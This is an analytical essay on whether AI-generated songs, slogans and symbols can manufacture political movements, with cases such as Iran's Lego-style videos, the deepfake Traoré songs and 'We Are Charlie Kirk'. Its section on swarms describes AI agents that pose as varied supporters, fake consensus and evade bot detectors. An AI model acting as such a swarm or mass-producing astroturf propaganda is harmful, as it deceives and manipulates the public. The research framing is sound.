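# Generated songs, slogans and symbols as tools of political mobilization

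## How shared songs, slogans and symbols serve political movements

Political movements commonly have their own songs, slogans and symbols. Abolitionists, suffragists, trade unionists and anti-apartheid activists all had them, as did the movements against them. Members sing the songs on marches, paint the slogans on walls and wear the symbols on their coats. For most of history, composing, performing, drawing or printing these things took skill and usually money. Generative AI models, which produce text, images or sound from a written description, now let anyone make them in minutes, in nearly any style and in many languages. Here, a generated song, slogan or symbol is one whose words, sound or image came wholly or mostly from such a model.

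Generative AI has clearly made political art cheap to produce, but people disagree about whether it lets someone manufacture a group's sense of identity or fake a popular movement well enough to matter. The answer depends on what songs, slogans and symbols did for movements before AI.

### Collective identity and mobilization

Collective identity is people's shared sense that they belong to one group with common interests and common opponents. It can begin from very little. The basic result comes from *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), by the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues. Schoolboys in Bristol estimated the number of dots on a screen or, in a second experiment, chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky without knowing who had painted which. The experimenters then assigned each boy to a group at random, but told him privately that the assignment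 was based on his answers. The boys did not know who else was in their group and never met as groups. Each boy divided points worth small sums of money between two others, identified only by code number and group, and could give none to himself.

Most boys favoured their own group. Some payment tables made them choose between more points for their group and a bigger lead over the other group. In one table, the options ran from 19 points for the boy's own group and 25 for the other, through 13 each, to 7 and 1. The first option would have earned his group the most points, but many choices leaned toward the last, where his group earned less and finished ahead.

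In the minimal-group experiments, a label was enough to bias how boys handed out somebody else's money. This cost the boys nothing, so the experiments don't show that a label would get people to march or give up an evening for their group. Researchers also disagree about why the label had this effect. In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993), David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues told some participants that their own payment was fixed, so that no fellow member could reward them, and the favouritism largely disappeared. They concluded that people favour their group because they expect its members to favour them back. If they are right, even a group identity based only on a label depends partly on beliefs about what other members will do, and people get some of those beliefs from songs and symbols.

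Mobilization means getting people to act for a cause by marching, voting, giving, joining or fighting. It is different from reaching or persuading people. Astroturfing means presenting a campaign run by a few organizers as the spontaneous action of many ordinary people. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on "grassroots". An organizer may do both, faking popular support in the hope of attracting real supporters.

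### What people use a shared song or symbol for

The simplest use of a shared symbol is to show who belongs to a movement. In 1908 the Women's Social and Political Union, the militant wing of the British suffrage campaign, adopted purple, white and green as its colours, and members could then recognise each other across a street by a ribbon. The design hardly matters for this purpose, as long as members wear it and other people don't. A machine-generated emblem would therefore work as well as any other if enough people adopted the same one.

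People also learn from a symbol that others are committed. Serbian students who founded the movement Otpor in 1998 to oppose Slobodan Milošević stencilled a clenched fist on walls around Belgrade. People who disliked the government but had kept quiet could see the fists and conclude that others shared their view, and that other passers-by were concluding the same (theorists call this common knowledge). The inference was sound because anyone painting a wall risked arrest, so each fist was evidence that someone was willing to take that risk. An image that one person can post ten thousand times is much weaker evidence, but it can still mislead viewers who don't know how it got there. Showing commitment is therefore the use of symbols most exposed to fakery.

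Shared songs also affect how people in a movement feel. Civil rights meetings in the United States often closed with "We Shall Overcome", which people sang with their arms crossed, holding their neighbours' hands. Martin Luther King Jr. said that "these freedom songs serve to give unity to a movement." Much of that unity arguably came from singing together, which a person listening to a recording alone does not experience.

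A song serves a movement only if other people take it up, and its words are a poor guide to whether they will. In 1795 a Philadelphia newspaper printed "Rights of Woman", feminist verses set to the tune of "God Save the King", but there is no evidence that any movement ever sang it. "Goodnight, Irene" has the words of a love song, but it came to seem like a protest song through its association with Lead Belly, a Black singer who had been in prison.

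### Reach, persuasion, identification and participation

If a party's supporters release a generated anthem and it gets a million plays, the play count is evidence for only one of four things that might have happened.

A song may reach people, meaning that they hear it. Platforms count this, though the counts are open to fraud. The song may also change some listeners' opinions. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to compare people who heard it with similar people who did not, preferably after choosing at random who hears it. A song may also lead listeners to identify with a movement, so that someone who has agreed with every line for years begins to say "we". Evidence of identification lies in how people describe themselves, whom they trust, and whether they take up the song or badge unprompted and keep it. Mobilization aims at participation, such as attendance, memberships, donations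 or votes. The song's effect on participation is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would have done anyway.

A song can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. The sociologist R. Serge Denisoff made a related distinction between "magnetic" protest songs, such as "Keep Your Eyes on the Prize", which attract people to a movement and hold them together, and "rhetorical" ones, such as Bob Dylan's "Masters of War", which aim to change political opinion. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss a magnetic song's success in drawing a crowd. The opposite mistake, treating a large view count as proof that a movement exists, is more common in writing about AI.

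### Making and releasing a generated song

To generate a song, a user writes a prompt such as "a defiant stadium anthem in Polish about rent". *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues, 2025) describes the process on Suno and Udio, the two services that did most to popularize the practice. On Suno, a language model writes lyrics from the prompt, and the service adds style tags, which are short labels for things like genre, instrument or mood. A text-to-music model then turns the lyrics and tags into a finished recording, including the vocals. Users who want more control can write the lyrics themselves and put cues in square brackets among the lines. Language was already a low barrier in 2024. Casini and colleagues collected 101,953 songs from the two sites between May and October of that year. English lyrics appeared in 71% of the Udio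 songs but only 47% of the Suno songs, where German, Russian and Spanish were the next most common languages.

Suno's chief product officer declined to explain how the company's current models work, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* (2026). More is public about Google's rival model, Lyria 3, which *Gemini’s Music Generator* identifies as a latent diffusion model. This kind of model starts with random noise in a compressed representation of sound and removes the noise in steps, guided by the text prompt, until music is left.

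Suno released its current models, the v6 family, on September 9, 2026. Users can listen to a track within seconds of writing the prompt, Engadget reports. They can also start from a photograph or a video, or replace a single lyric without regenerating the whole song. A track can last up to eight minutes, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*. Each request produces two versions, and the company uses signals about which one the user prefers in order to learn what people enjoy in a song, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

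Suno's prices are low, but subscribers have gotten less for their money since September 3. A Pro subscription costs $8 to $10 a month and allows 20 downloads, while Premier costs $24 to $30 and allows 60, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Tianshi (2026), in *Suno*, a company profile on an investment firm's research site, put the Pro plan's monthly credits at up to 500 songs. A subscriber who pays $10 and uses the full allowance therefore pays two cents per song generated, or fifty cents per song that can be downloaded and published. The free plan provides credits for ten songs a day (Suno, *What type of plan do I have?*) but only seven downloads in total, and users may not put those on streaming services.

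Suno says in its *Upcoming Changes FAQ* that the download caps are meant to make it "harder for bad actors to mass-export music". However, users on any plan can share any number of songs by link, and Premier subscribers can download without limit from Suno's editing suite. The caps won't affect a campaign that wants one anthem, but they might hinder one that wants a different song for each of ten thousand voters, unless it is willing to send links.

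Other services have different limits. Udio disabled all downloads after it settled a copyright suit with Universal Music in October 2025. Google offers Lyria 3 free to adults in its Gemini app. The model makes songs with lyrics in eight languages and adds a cover image from Google's image generator. The songs last 30 seconds, which is short for an anthem but about right for a social media clip.

A song's maker normally gets it onto Spotify or a similar service through a music distributor, a company that places recordings on streaming services and can withdraw them. The maker uploads the audio file, a cover image, which another model can generate, and an artist name, which can be invented. The maker can also post a clip on a short-video platform such as TikTok, where other users can add the sound to their own videos and bring the song to new viewers. Tianshi reports that 84% of the songs that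 entered Billboard's global chart in 2024 had first gone viral on TikTok. This reuse makes the song a meme, meaning an image, clip, phrase or sound that people copy, alter and pass on. Reuse is also the one step that the maker cannot simply get from a model, although a maker with enough fake accounts can imitate it.

Far more songs come out of these services than anyone hears. Suno's users were making 7 million a day in December 2025, according to Tianshi. The French streaming service Deezer, which runs its own detector, was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The dates and the range of tools differ, but the gap is so wide that most generated songs evidently never reach a streaming service. On peak days those tracks made up more than half of everything delivered to Deezer, yet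 they drew only 1 to 3% of its streams, partly because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Even that small share overstates the audience, because Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent. The fraud was mostly aimed at collecting royalties, but the same method would make a political song look popular.

Even so, real listeners do come across generated music. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, and the figure covers all kinds of music, so it is evidence only of reach and not of the later items on the list.

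### Images, slogans and the word "slopaganda"

Images and slogans take fewer steps to produce than songs. An image model turns a description into a poster, logo or cartoon, usually in less than a minute, and the user can post it directly, without a distributor. A general chatbot can write fifty slogans, translate them and adapt them for students or pensioners in about the time it takes to read them. Slogans are also the hardest of the three to trace, because four words on a placard look the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

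Such material is now called "slopaganda", which Oxford University Press chose as its Word of the Year on December 1, 2026. Heaton (2026), in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, defines it as "low-quality propaganda produced using generative artificial intelligence" and distributed widely online. A magazine used the word in 1925 for Hollywood gossip, when "slop" meant unappetizing mush, and three academics, Michał Klincewicz, Mark Alfano and Amir Ebrahimi Fard, revived it in 2025 for political messages made with AI. Its relative frequency rose by 1300% in a year, presumably from a small base. Casper Grathwohl, who heads Oxford's dictionaries division, distinguishes slopaganda from deepfakes, which are meant to deceive. Much slopaganda is openly absurd, and his example is a picture of Canada geese with human hands carrying machine guns. The term implies low quality, but a generated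 song can be well made, so not every generated song or symbol is slopaganda.

### Three views

One view is that a few people can now manufacture a political movement, because generative tools let them supply the songs, symbols and apparent crowds that once took thousands of people. Another is that songs and symbols follow movements and cannot create them, since grievances, organizers and trust between members have to come first. A third is that the main change is in who makes political art, as supporters and outsiders take over work that parties and professionals used to do. The disagreement is largely over evidence about whether songs and memes have ever moved people to act, whether audiences care that a machine made what they hear, whether a song made for one listener can bind a group, and whether faked popularity can start a real following.

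## The view that political movements can now be manufactured

Some researchers think generative AI could let a handful of people do what used to take a whole movement. They seldom set out the full argument in one place, but their claims fit together roughly like this:

1. Movements need shared songs, slogans and symbols, through which members recognize each other and see that others are committed.
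2. Making these used to take talent, money and time.
3. Generative AI removes most of those costs.
4. AI-run accounts can pose as supporters and make a campaign look popular.
5. People decide whether to join partly by looking at who seems to have joined already.

If all five are true, a small group can produce something that looks like a movement, and it may then become one.

The second premise holds better for some kinds of culture than for others. Recording an anthem or making an animated film used to require a studio, but stencils and four-word slogans were always cheap. Because a choir or a film was expensive, it was some evidence of a group's size, just as each fist Otpor's members painted was evidence of commitment because they risked arrest. Listeners who still treat songs as evidence of size will overestimate the groups that release generated ones.

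The claim that a fake movement can become a real one depends on the fifth premise. Suppose a thousand fake accounts share an anthem, and a hundred real people believe the accounts are genuine and join. The next newcomer then finds a hundred actual members, and the organizers can begin to retire the fake accounts. The deception only has to work early on, when a real movement would be at its weakest. Researchers have begun to test parts of this process with AIPasta, many AI-written variants of one message posted to look like independent opinions.

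### Scale, scope and speed

Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, who gave the word "slopaganda" its current meaning, make the fullest case for the third premise. Their paper *Slopaganda* (2025) argues that slopaganda differs from older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed. Scale is the volume of material, which a model can produce faster than any content farm. Scope is variety, since a model can write a different page for each reader, based on where they live and what they have clicked on, whereas every reader of a newspaper gets the same page. Speed is how fast the material spreads through social networks and recommendation algorithms. The paper more tentatively adds persuasiveness, because people tend to rate a statement as truer after meeting it several times (the illusory truth effect), and content that is cheap to produce makes it easy to repeat a statement.

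Most of this concerns belief. They come closest to discussing mobilization when they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Adam Morton between the ideologues who orchestrate an atrocity, the bureaucrats who authorize it and the foot soldiers who carry it out. Slopaganda gives the foot soldiers a rationale and "may even persuade others to join" them. The bureaucrats don't have to believe it, as long as it gives them a plausible justification. So propaganda can help people act without changing anyone's mind, although the bureaucrats in this example already belong to an organization.

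Klincewicz and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from the psychology of attention and memory, and from cases that predate generative AI. In one, the American broadcaster Sinclair had its local news presenters in many towns read out an identical warning about fake news. Some of their examples from 2024 involve generative AI, such as the pictures Donald Trump posted to suggest that Taylor Swift had endorsed him. But they exclude these from their definition because they were one-off posts by people who already had huge audiences.

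They expect small effects, and argue that small effects on hundreds of millions of people can change the outcome of an election. That is plausible where a few thousand votes settle the result, but less plausible for movements, which depend on large changes in relatively few people, because a slight shift in attitude rarely leads someone to give up their free time. A defender could reply that some people are always close to acting, and that one in ten thousand of 200 million is 20,000, enough for a sizeable march. But those people would have to live near each other, and someone would have to tell them where to meet.

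### Swarms of simulated supporters

The fourth premise is about the crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how AI could supply one. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, work toward a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older bots mostly repeated one message, and detectors caught them by the repetition. Each member of a swarm could have its own face, history and slang, and post at irregular hours.

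The agents could enter many unconnected communities, express the same view in each community's own idiom and like one another's posts, until the view seemed to have support everywhere. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus. They expect it to work because people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. Agents that stayed for a long time might gradually change a community's "language, symbols, and identity". The agents might also get people to act, even without being influential, because mobilization often begins at the edges of a social network.

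They describe these forecasts as "conditional claims". The evidence for the components is stronger than the evidence for the whole. Language models have changed people's beliefs in laboratory conversations, and a state-backed propaganda campaign that adopted AI produced more articles without a detectable loss of credibility. They cite an experiment on tipping a group's norms by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in which people earned money by agreeing on a name for a pictured face. Once about a quarter of a group were confederates pushing a new name, the rest usually adopted it. But switching names cost the participants nothing and earned them money as soon as others switched too, so the experiment resembles picking up a slogan more than joining a march.

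The best real-world evidence that Schroeder and colleagues discuss counts against their argument. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a network of fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI would remove. However, Eady and colleagues also found that the exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, so a larger output might only have reached the same people more often.

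By late 2026 researchers still had no clear case of a swarm at work. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They set out a ladder of four levels:

- people who use AI to write, translate or vary messages
- networks of fake personas that people direct
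- agents that adapt their tactics with little supervision
- agents that revise their own intermediate goals

Generated songs are on the lowest level, however many there are. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before autonomous ones. A central team would supply generated material, and influencers, activists and ordinary users would choose, edit and post it under their own names, so that the campaign looked grassroots. This is probably the most workable way to fake a movement, but it needs willing people, whom the original argument assumed a small group could do without.

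### Explosive Media

The case that best fits the argument about cost comes from Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel. *Explosive Media*, an investigation by RRM Canada, the Canadian government's unit for tracking foreign information operations, traces the history of a small Tehran outlet of the same name. The outlet opened Telegram and Instagram accounts on June 25, 2025. It posted one-minute videos in Farsi, in which human hosts talked about that month's twelve-day war, but few people watched. On March 7, 2026, about a week into the new war, it switched to AI animations in English, with Lego-style figures and rap soundtracks.

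*Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*, published by the Middle East Institute, NUS, describes a video set to an AI-generated diss track, in which a plastic Donald Trump fidgets in a war room while missiles fly toward their targets. It puts the team behind the video at fewer than ten people. The missiles carry the labels "For Hiroshima" and "For Flight 655", the latter referring to an Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. Team members say in *Lego Propaganda* (Tabriz, 2026) that they are between 19 and 25 years old and can make a two-minute video in under 24 hours. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told RTÉ News that only a few years ago such content would have taken at least weeks to make.

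The number of people who watched is uncertain. RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users worldwide saw one of the videos in March, and thinks the true number was likely 200 million, noting that platforms frequently removed the videos. Elsewhere in the same document, however, it describes the 83 million as "total views". Platforms generally publish counts of views, not distinct viewers, so the analysts probably added up views, and one person could account for dozens of them. Even so, the audience was very large. RRM Canada considers this likely the most widely viewed foreign information operation since the start of 2026.

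Russian and Iranian state media helped at the start by promoting the first Lego-style video on X within 12 hours. Tabriz reports that the intelligence firm Graphika found Iran's Tasnim news agency and Russia's RT also reposted later videos within an hour of their release. But only about 4 million of the 83 million views came from accounts in Russia or Iran, and RRM Canada concludes that state media did little to sustain the videos' spread after the launch. Some views from other countries could have been bought, which location figures wouldn't show, but the simplest explanation is that a great many foreigners enjoyed the videos and shared them.

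Iran also had a more familiar kind of organized help from two coordinated networks on X, which drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war, according to ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). That total covers false, misleading and AI-generated posts, and does not measure Explosive Media's audience.

Explosive Media says it is independent of the government, but there is a fair amount of circumstantial evidence against this. According to RRM Canada, a man who appears in more than twenty of the outlet's Farsi videos is probably a former member of Saeed Jalili's social media team. Jalili represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In June 2025 the same man appeared on Jalili's Telegram account, telling subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS argued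 that Iran had restricted its internet so severely that anyone with the bandwidth to generate and upload such videos had to be cooperating with the government, "officially or unofficially" (Fortune, 2026).

The group's account has shifted. According to The Jerusalem Post, a representative who calls himself "Mr Explosive" first denied to the BBC that he worked for the Iranian government, then admitted under questioning that the government was a "customer". He again claimed independence in an interview that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN posted on November 30, 2026. According to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), he said in that interview that the group earns money by selling and licensing its music, and that a member of the US armed forces sends it part of his monthly pay.

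In April YouTube shut down Explosive Media's channel for "violent content". "Are our LEGO-style animations actually violent?" the group asked, as quoted in Consortium News' *Iran Blasts YouTube Ban on Lego Mockery Videos* (2026). The spokesman of Iran's foreign ministry also protested and said the channel was independent and had grown organically, though his support may have made that claim less convincing. By then the group also had accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Bluesky, Spotify and several other services. The ban also became part of the group's appeal. At the Coachella festival in California, the singer of the Strokes told the crowd that he had wanted to show one of the videos, and complained that YouTube or the government was deleting them.

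### The songs for Ibrahim Traoré

Explosive Media was one team with one style, but it is much harder to say who was behind the songs for Ibrahim Traoré, the army captain who seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2022. In the spring of 2025, AI-generated voices and pictures made it appear that Beyoncé, Rihanna, Selena Gomez, Eminem and R. Kelly had all recorded a song called "God Protect Ibrahim Traoré". France 24's *Hundreds of deepfake music videos are celebrating the president of Burkina Faso* (2025) explains that none of them had. One video shows Beyoncé kneeling in tearful prayer. In another, quoted by New Lines Magazine, a simulated Eminem raps that "they tryna paint him like a villain cuz he won't kneel".

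The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1094* records at least 294 such videos on 127 YouTube channels between March and May 2025, with a total of more than 8 million views. That is a little over two videos per channel and about 27,000 views per video, but a few videos drew far more views than the rest. A video with a fake R. Kelly had 1.8 million views when the BBC interviewed its maker. If the total includes that video, the others averaged about 21,000.

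The BBC's *How influencers dey use deepfakes, celebrities and misinformation* quotes the maker, a 33-year-old Nigerian named Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth. He called himself a fan of Traoré and said he had made the video only because of "the 'Ibrahim Traoré' effect". It had earned him $2,000 through YouTube's advertising programme, or about $1.10 per thousand views. At Nigeria's minimum wage, then worth roughly $45 a month, that is more than three years' pay. Such earnings give people a reason to make these videos whether or not they support Traoré.

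There are some grounds for suspecting that someone coordinated the songs. The year before they appeared, DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024) found accounts that praised Traoré and attacked the French president, Emmanuel Macron. At least eight accounts seemed to use AI for their scripts and narration, and several of the anti-Macron videos opened with the same word, "Incroyable". DAIDAC's *Inside the AI-driven Propaganda Elevating Burkina Faso’s Leader, Ibrahim Traore*, an investigation by West African fact-checkers, describes Traoré's online image as "meticulously crafted" and counts hundreds of AI-generated videos of him on TikTok alone.

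The songs look less organized. New Lines Magazine found channels reusing the same lyrics with new melodies and different celebrities, and giving several different songs the same title. A coordinated campaign might do that to save effort, but so might strangers copying what had worked for others, and 127 channels with a couple of videos each look more like the work of strangers. Fans and people after advertising money probably made most of the songs, in a climate that more deliberate propaganda had helped to create. One creator's account of his motives doesn't establish why others made songs. If it is typical, though, no small group was making them, so they are poor evidence that a small group can manufacture a movement.

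### What the audiences did

Both cases show that generated songs and animations can reach millions of people, which supports the third premise. But the conclusion depends on more than reaching viewers, and there is little evidence of anything more.

The most suggestive signs of participation in the Iranian case come from *Iran's Lego team*, an interview with the group that Θωμά (2026) translated for a Greek news site. The interviewer, an activist, asks how the group felt on seeing Americans lip-sync and dance to its songs. She also mentions that a Greek campaign to close the American naval base at Souda Bay in Crete had begun to make similar videos. The lip-syncing is some evidence of participation, because a maker cannot get that kind of reuse from a model. But people lip-sync to songs they find funny, and both the interviewer and the translator plainly admired the group. The Greek campaigners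 already had a cause and took a style from Tehran to promote it.

Other people took up the videos' claims or format. A partisan TikTok influencer in the United States told her viewers that the videos had been "shockingly accurate so far", according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. She was referring to a video that presented the American rescue of a downed airman as a cover story. Mako's *נחשף מי עומד מאחורי סרטוני תעמולת הלגו האיראניים* (2026) reports that an Iranian-American whose similar videos praise Iran had nearly 160,000 followers by July. It is unclear how much Explosive Media's example influenced him. Critics of the Iranian government also used the format, in a video that shows a crowd dragging the country's new leader away.

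The American serviceman's monthly donation is the only reported act that required a sacrifice from anyone. It would be remarkable if real, but the only source for it is the group itself, which asks its audience for donations and would like others to think that Americans give.

American opposition to the war had causes other than the videos. 404 Media (2026) cites a Pew poll in which 61% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict, at a time of rising petrol prices and a falling stock market. Several analysts say the videos did well because they played on divisions and complaints that Americans already had. Because those divisions and complaints came first, it is very difficult to tell whether the videos changed anything.

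Thousands of people did rally for Traoré in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, on April 30, 2025, while the songs were spreading. But the government had just announced that it had foiled a coup, and the head of US Africa Command had recently accused Traoré of misusing the country's gold. Either would have been reason enough for his supporters to turn out. The same events may have inspired some of the songs. View counts don't show whether the songs brought anyone to the rally.

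None of this refutes the argument, because neither case fully tested it. Explosive Media gave its foreign audience nothing to join. It asked for cryptocurrency and sold music, but it had no membership list and called no demonstrations, so even viewers it fully persuaded could do little except share the next video. The Traoré songs faked celebrity endorsements, not a crowd of ordinary supporters. Neither campaign started from nothing. The Iranian campaign had a war as its subject and probably had state backing, and Traoré had been running a country for more than two years before a song about him used a fake Beyoncé voice.

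## The view that songs and symbols follow movements and cannot create them

Sceptics would say that people usually take up a song or symbol once they already have a reason to act together, and that a song that comes before the reason does not catch on, however good it is. They accept that generative AI has made political art nearly free, but doubt that its price ever held movements back. A movement needs people's attention and trust, a widely shared grievance, and some organization through which people can act on it, none of which a music generator supplies.

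The argument about attention and trust comes mainly from researchers who study misinformation, and the argument about organization from sociologists who study social movements.

### Demand, attention and trust

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, set out the argument about demand in the year after ChatGPT's release, when many commentators were predicting a flood of AI falsehoods. They pointed out that a larger supply raises consumption only if supply was short before or people wanted something they couldn't find, and that neither was true of misinformation. The web already held far more of it than anyone read, and a small group of very active users did most of the reading. Those users had the same access as everyone else, but they tended to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they went looking for it. The hard part of spreading a falsehood was reaching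 people, and a tool for writing more falsehoods didn't make that easier.

Part of the case rested on the limits of 2023 models, such as how little a chatbot knew about its user, and is now dated. The argument about demand has held up better because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. It would be weaker if swarms of AI accounts made it cheap to reach people as well.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, restated the argument after the 2024 elections and gave more weight to trust. They argue that AI can improve a video's quality but can hardly make people trust whoever posted it. A shaky smartphone clip shared by the BBC will, in their view, have more influence than a polished one from an ordinary user, because viewers rely on the BBC to have checked it. Campante, Durante and colleagues, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, reported consistent results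 from the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Making readers more worried about AI fakes lowered their trust in news, including that newspaper. Yet they visited its site 2.5% more often, and over five months the rate at which subscribers left fell by about a third. If political groups benefit in the same way, an increase in fakes would help familiar unions, churches and parties at the expense of new, unknown movements.

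Evidence from the 2024 elections also supports the sceptics. Simon and Altay cite a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, of which fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. They also cite Meta's report that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on those elections but not subtler ones. These figures are two years old, and Explosive Media's audience in 2026 shows that generated propaganda can become very popular. A sceptic would answer that the Iranian videos met an existing demand, since many of the people who shared them already opposed the war.

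The argument fits songs less well than it fits falsehoods. Anyone could always make up a rumour, but anthems used to be expensive to record, so good ones may have been scarce. But a movement seldom needs a new song, because it can use a hymn or pop song that its members already know, and there were a huge number of those long before AI.

### Recruitment through people one knows

The best evidence on organization comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that took volunteers, most of them white Northern students, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. Three people were murdered within ten days, according to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, and hundreds of others went through bombings, beatings and arrests that summer.

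The sociologist Doug McAdam found the volunteers' original application forms and used them in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). The forms covered 720 people who went to Mississippi and 241 who applied but never showed up. Applicants had filled them in beforehand, so later events could not have influenced their answers. They were asked about their reasons for applying, their past activism and the organizations they belonged to. They were also asked to name people who should receive news of their summer, which showed McAdam roughly who knew whom.

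In *Freedom Summer*, in a passage reproduced in *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam writes that the volunteers who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work and had more and closer ties to other volunteers than those who stayed at home, but were not appreciably more committed to the project. "Attitudes dispose people to action", but people need social ties to act on those attitudes. Someone whose friends are going has company on the bus and has to explain themselves if they drop out.

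If McAdam's finding about Freedom Summer holds generally, a song that changes how a million strangers feel will produce few activists unless some of them know each other. But everyone McAdam studied had already applied, so his data are much less useful for explaining why people applied, which is where a song might have helped, than for explaining who followed through. Freedom Summer was also far more demanding than most causes, and someone might well go to a Saturday march alone because of a video.

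In *Music and Social Movements* (1998), Ron Eyerman and Andrew Jamison give music a larger role. They argue that songs carry a movement's ideas and memories and outlast its organizations, so a later generation can rework them. On this account, a song can help start a movement, but usually because an earlier movement gave it meaning, and a newly generated anthem has no such history.

### "We Are Charlie Kirk"

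"We Are Charlie Kirk", the most popular AI-generated political song of 2025, is a good test of the sceptical view. On September 10 a gunman killed Kirk, the founder of the conservative student organization Turning Point USA, while he was speaking at Utah Valley University. Supporters were soon using the phrase "We are Charlie Kirk". On September 16 an act called Spalexma released the song, the last track on the album *Charlie Kirk Forever Alive*.

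Little is known about Spalexma, which has no social media presence. Musicology Now's *“We Are Charlie Kirk” and the Gospel According to AI* reports that Spalexma had released nearly 300 songs since December 2024, most of them Christian, and only ten before that, all in Russian. The Kirk song imitates the white gospel ballads of the 1980s, and its loud, swelling chorus begins "We are Charlie Kirk, we carry the flame".

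At first the song had a small, sincere audience of Kirk's admirers, who listened to it in their grief and used it in tribute videos. One YouTube upload drew about 57,900 views in its first two months, according to the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. In November, it began to spread among people who found it ridiculous. A TikTok user who called it the worst song they had ever heard got more than eight million views. Others filmed their relatives' reactions to it or tricked friends into opening it. DJs made remixes, including one in the style of Brazilian funk.

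That month the song reached first place on Spotify's global viral chart, which tracks how fast songs are catching on. In December it reached number 21 on Billboard's Hot Christian Songs chart, which counts sincere and mocking streams equally. In January 2026 a generated parody, "We are Jerome Powell", followed news that the Trump administration was investigating the head of the US central bank. By September 2026 the original had 6.7 million views on YouTube and more than 12 million streams on Spotify, according to *The infinite online afterlife of Charlie Kirk* (Park, 2026). VOX ATL counted over 636,000 TikTok videos that used the song and described them all as making light of Kirk's death, though some must have been sincere.

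The mockery came from the far right as well as the left. KJZZ's *Charlie Kirk memes have taken over the internet* (2026), an interview with the Politico reporter Calder McHugh, traces many of the related memes to the "groypers", a far-right online group that had long despised Kirk as too close to the establishment. These memes put his face on other people's bodies, often with the song playing. Don Caldwell, the editor of Know Your Meme, told Park that Kirk's supporters had made the jokes more tempting by treating him as sacred and punishing disrespect. In August 2026, the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker led a live audience in singing the song, which KOTA's *Hasan Piker sings mocking ‘We Are Charlie Kirk’ song* (2026) described as apparent mockery.

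The recording was the same in September and November, but its audience had changed, and the new listeners gave it a different meaning that its maker could do nothing about. Listeners do this to songs by human musicians too, but a human singer can object in public, and fans may take the singer's side. Spalexma had no public face and almost no fans. Charts and play counts did not distinguish the two audiences, so anyone who used them to measure support for Kirk would have been badly wrong.

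The song was also irrelevant to the recruitment that did take place. *One year after Charlie Kirk's death* (Moore, 2026) describes Jacob York, a student at a small Christian university near Chicago, who decided on the night of the killing to start a Turning Point chapter. So many people were doing the same that the website kept showing a message to try again later, and he submitted the request about six times. York had a grievance, an organization to join and a way to sign up before the song existed.

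A year later, Turning Point claimed more than a million students in 3,500 high school clubs and 1,500 college chapters, and said it was still growing in nearly every way. Some of its student leaders disagreed. One told Moore that interest in conservative groups was low and might be falling, and others blamed Kirk's absence, the Iran war and conspiracy theories about his death. The song gained most of its plays during the same months. No one has followed individual listeners to see whether they joined, so the song may have recruited some of them, but its popularity plainly did not match the movement's strength.

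Speed of production made no difference either. The rapper Tom MacDonald released a tribute called "Charlie" within 36 hours of the killing, more than four days before Spalexma's, according to DJRobBlog's *Likely Written Before Kirk’s Death Certificate Dried* (2025). MacDonald's song entered the main Billboard chart at number 77, with about 4.5 million streams in its first full week. Many mourners wanted songs they already knew. In the week of Kirk's memorial service, the three best-selling Christian downloads in the United States were all worship songs performed there, and sales of each rose at least sevenfold. All three predated the killing and became part of the mourning because a full stadium heard them at the service.

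Other generated tributes gained trust by imitating the voices of famous singers. Nearly all carried a notice that the content was synthetic, but PolitiFact found many viewers who thought they were real. One wrote "Thank you, Justin" under a song that Justin Bieber had never sung. This is a weak point in the sceptics' argument, because a cloned voice makes a stranger's message seem trustworthy, at least until the singer denies it. But viewers thanked Bieber, and their trust came from his career.

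### The pirate flag and the English flag

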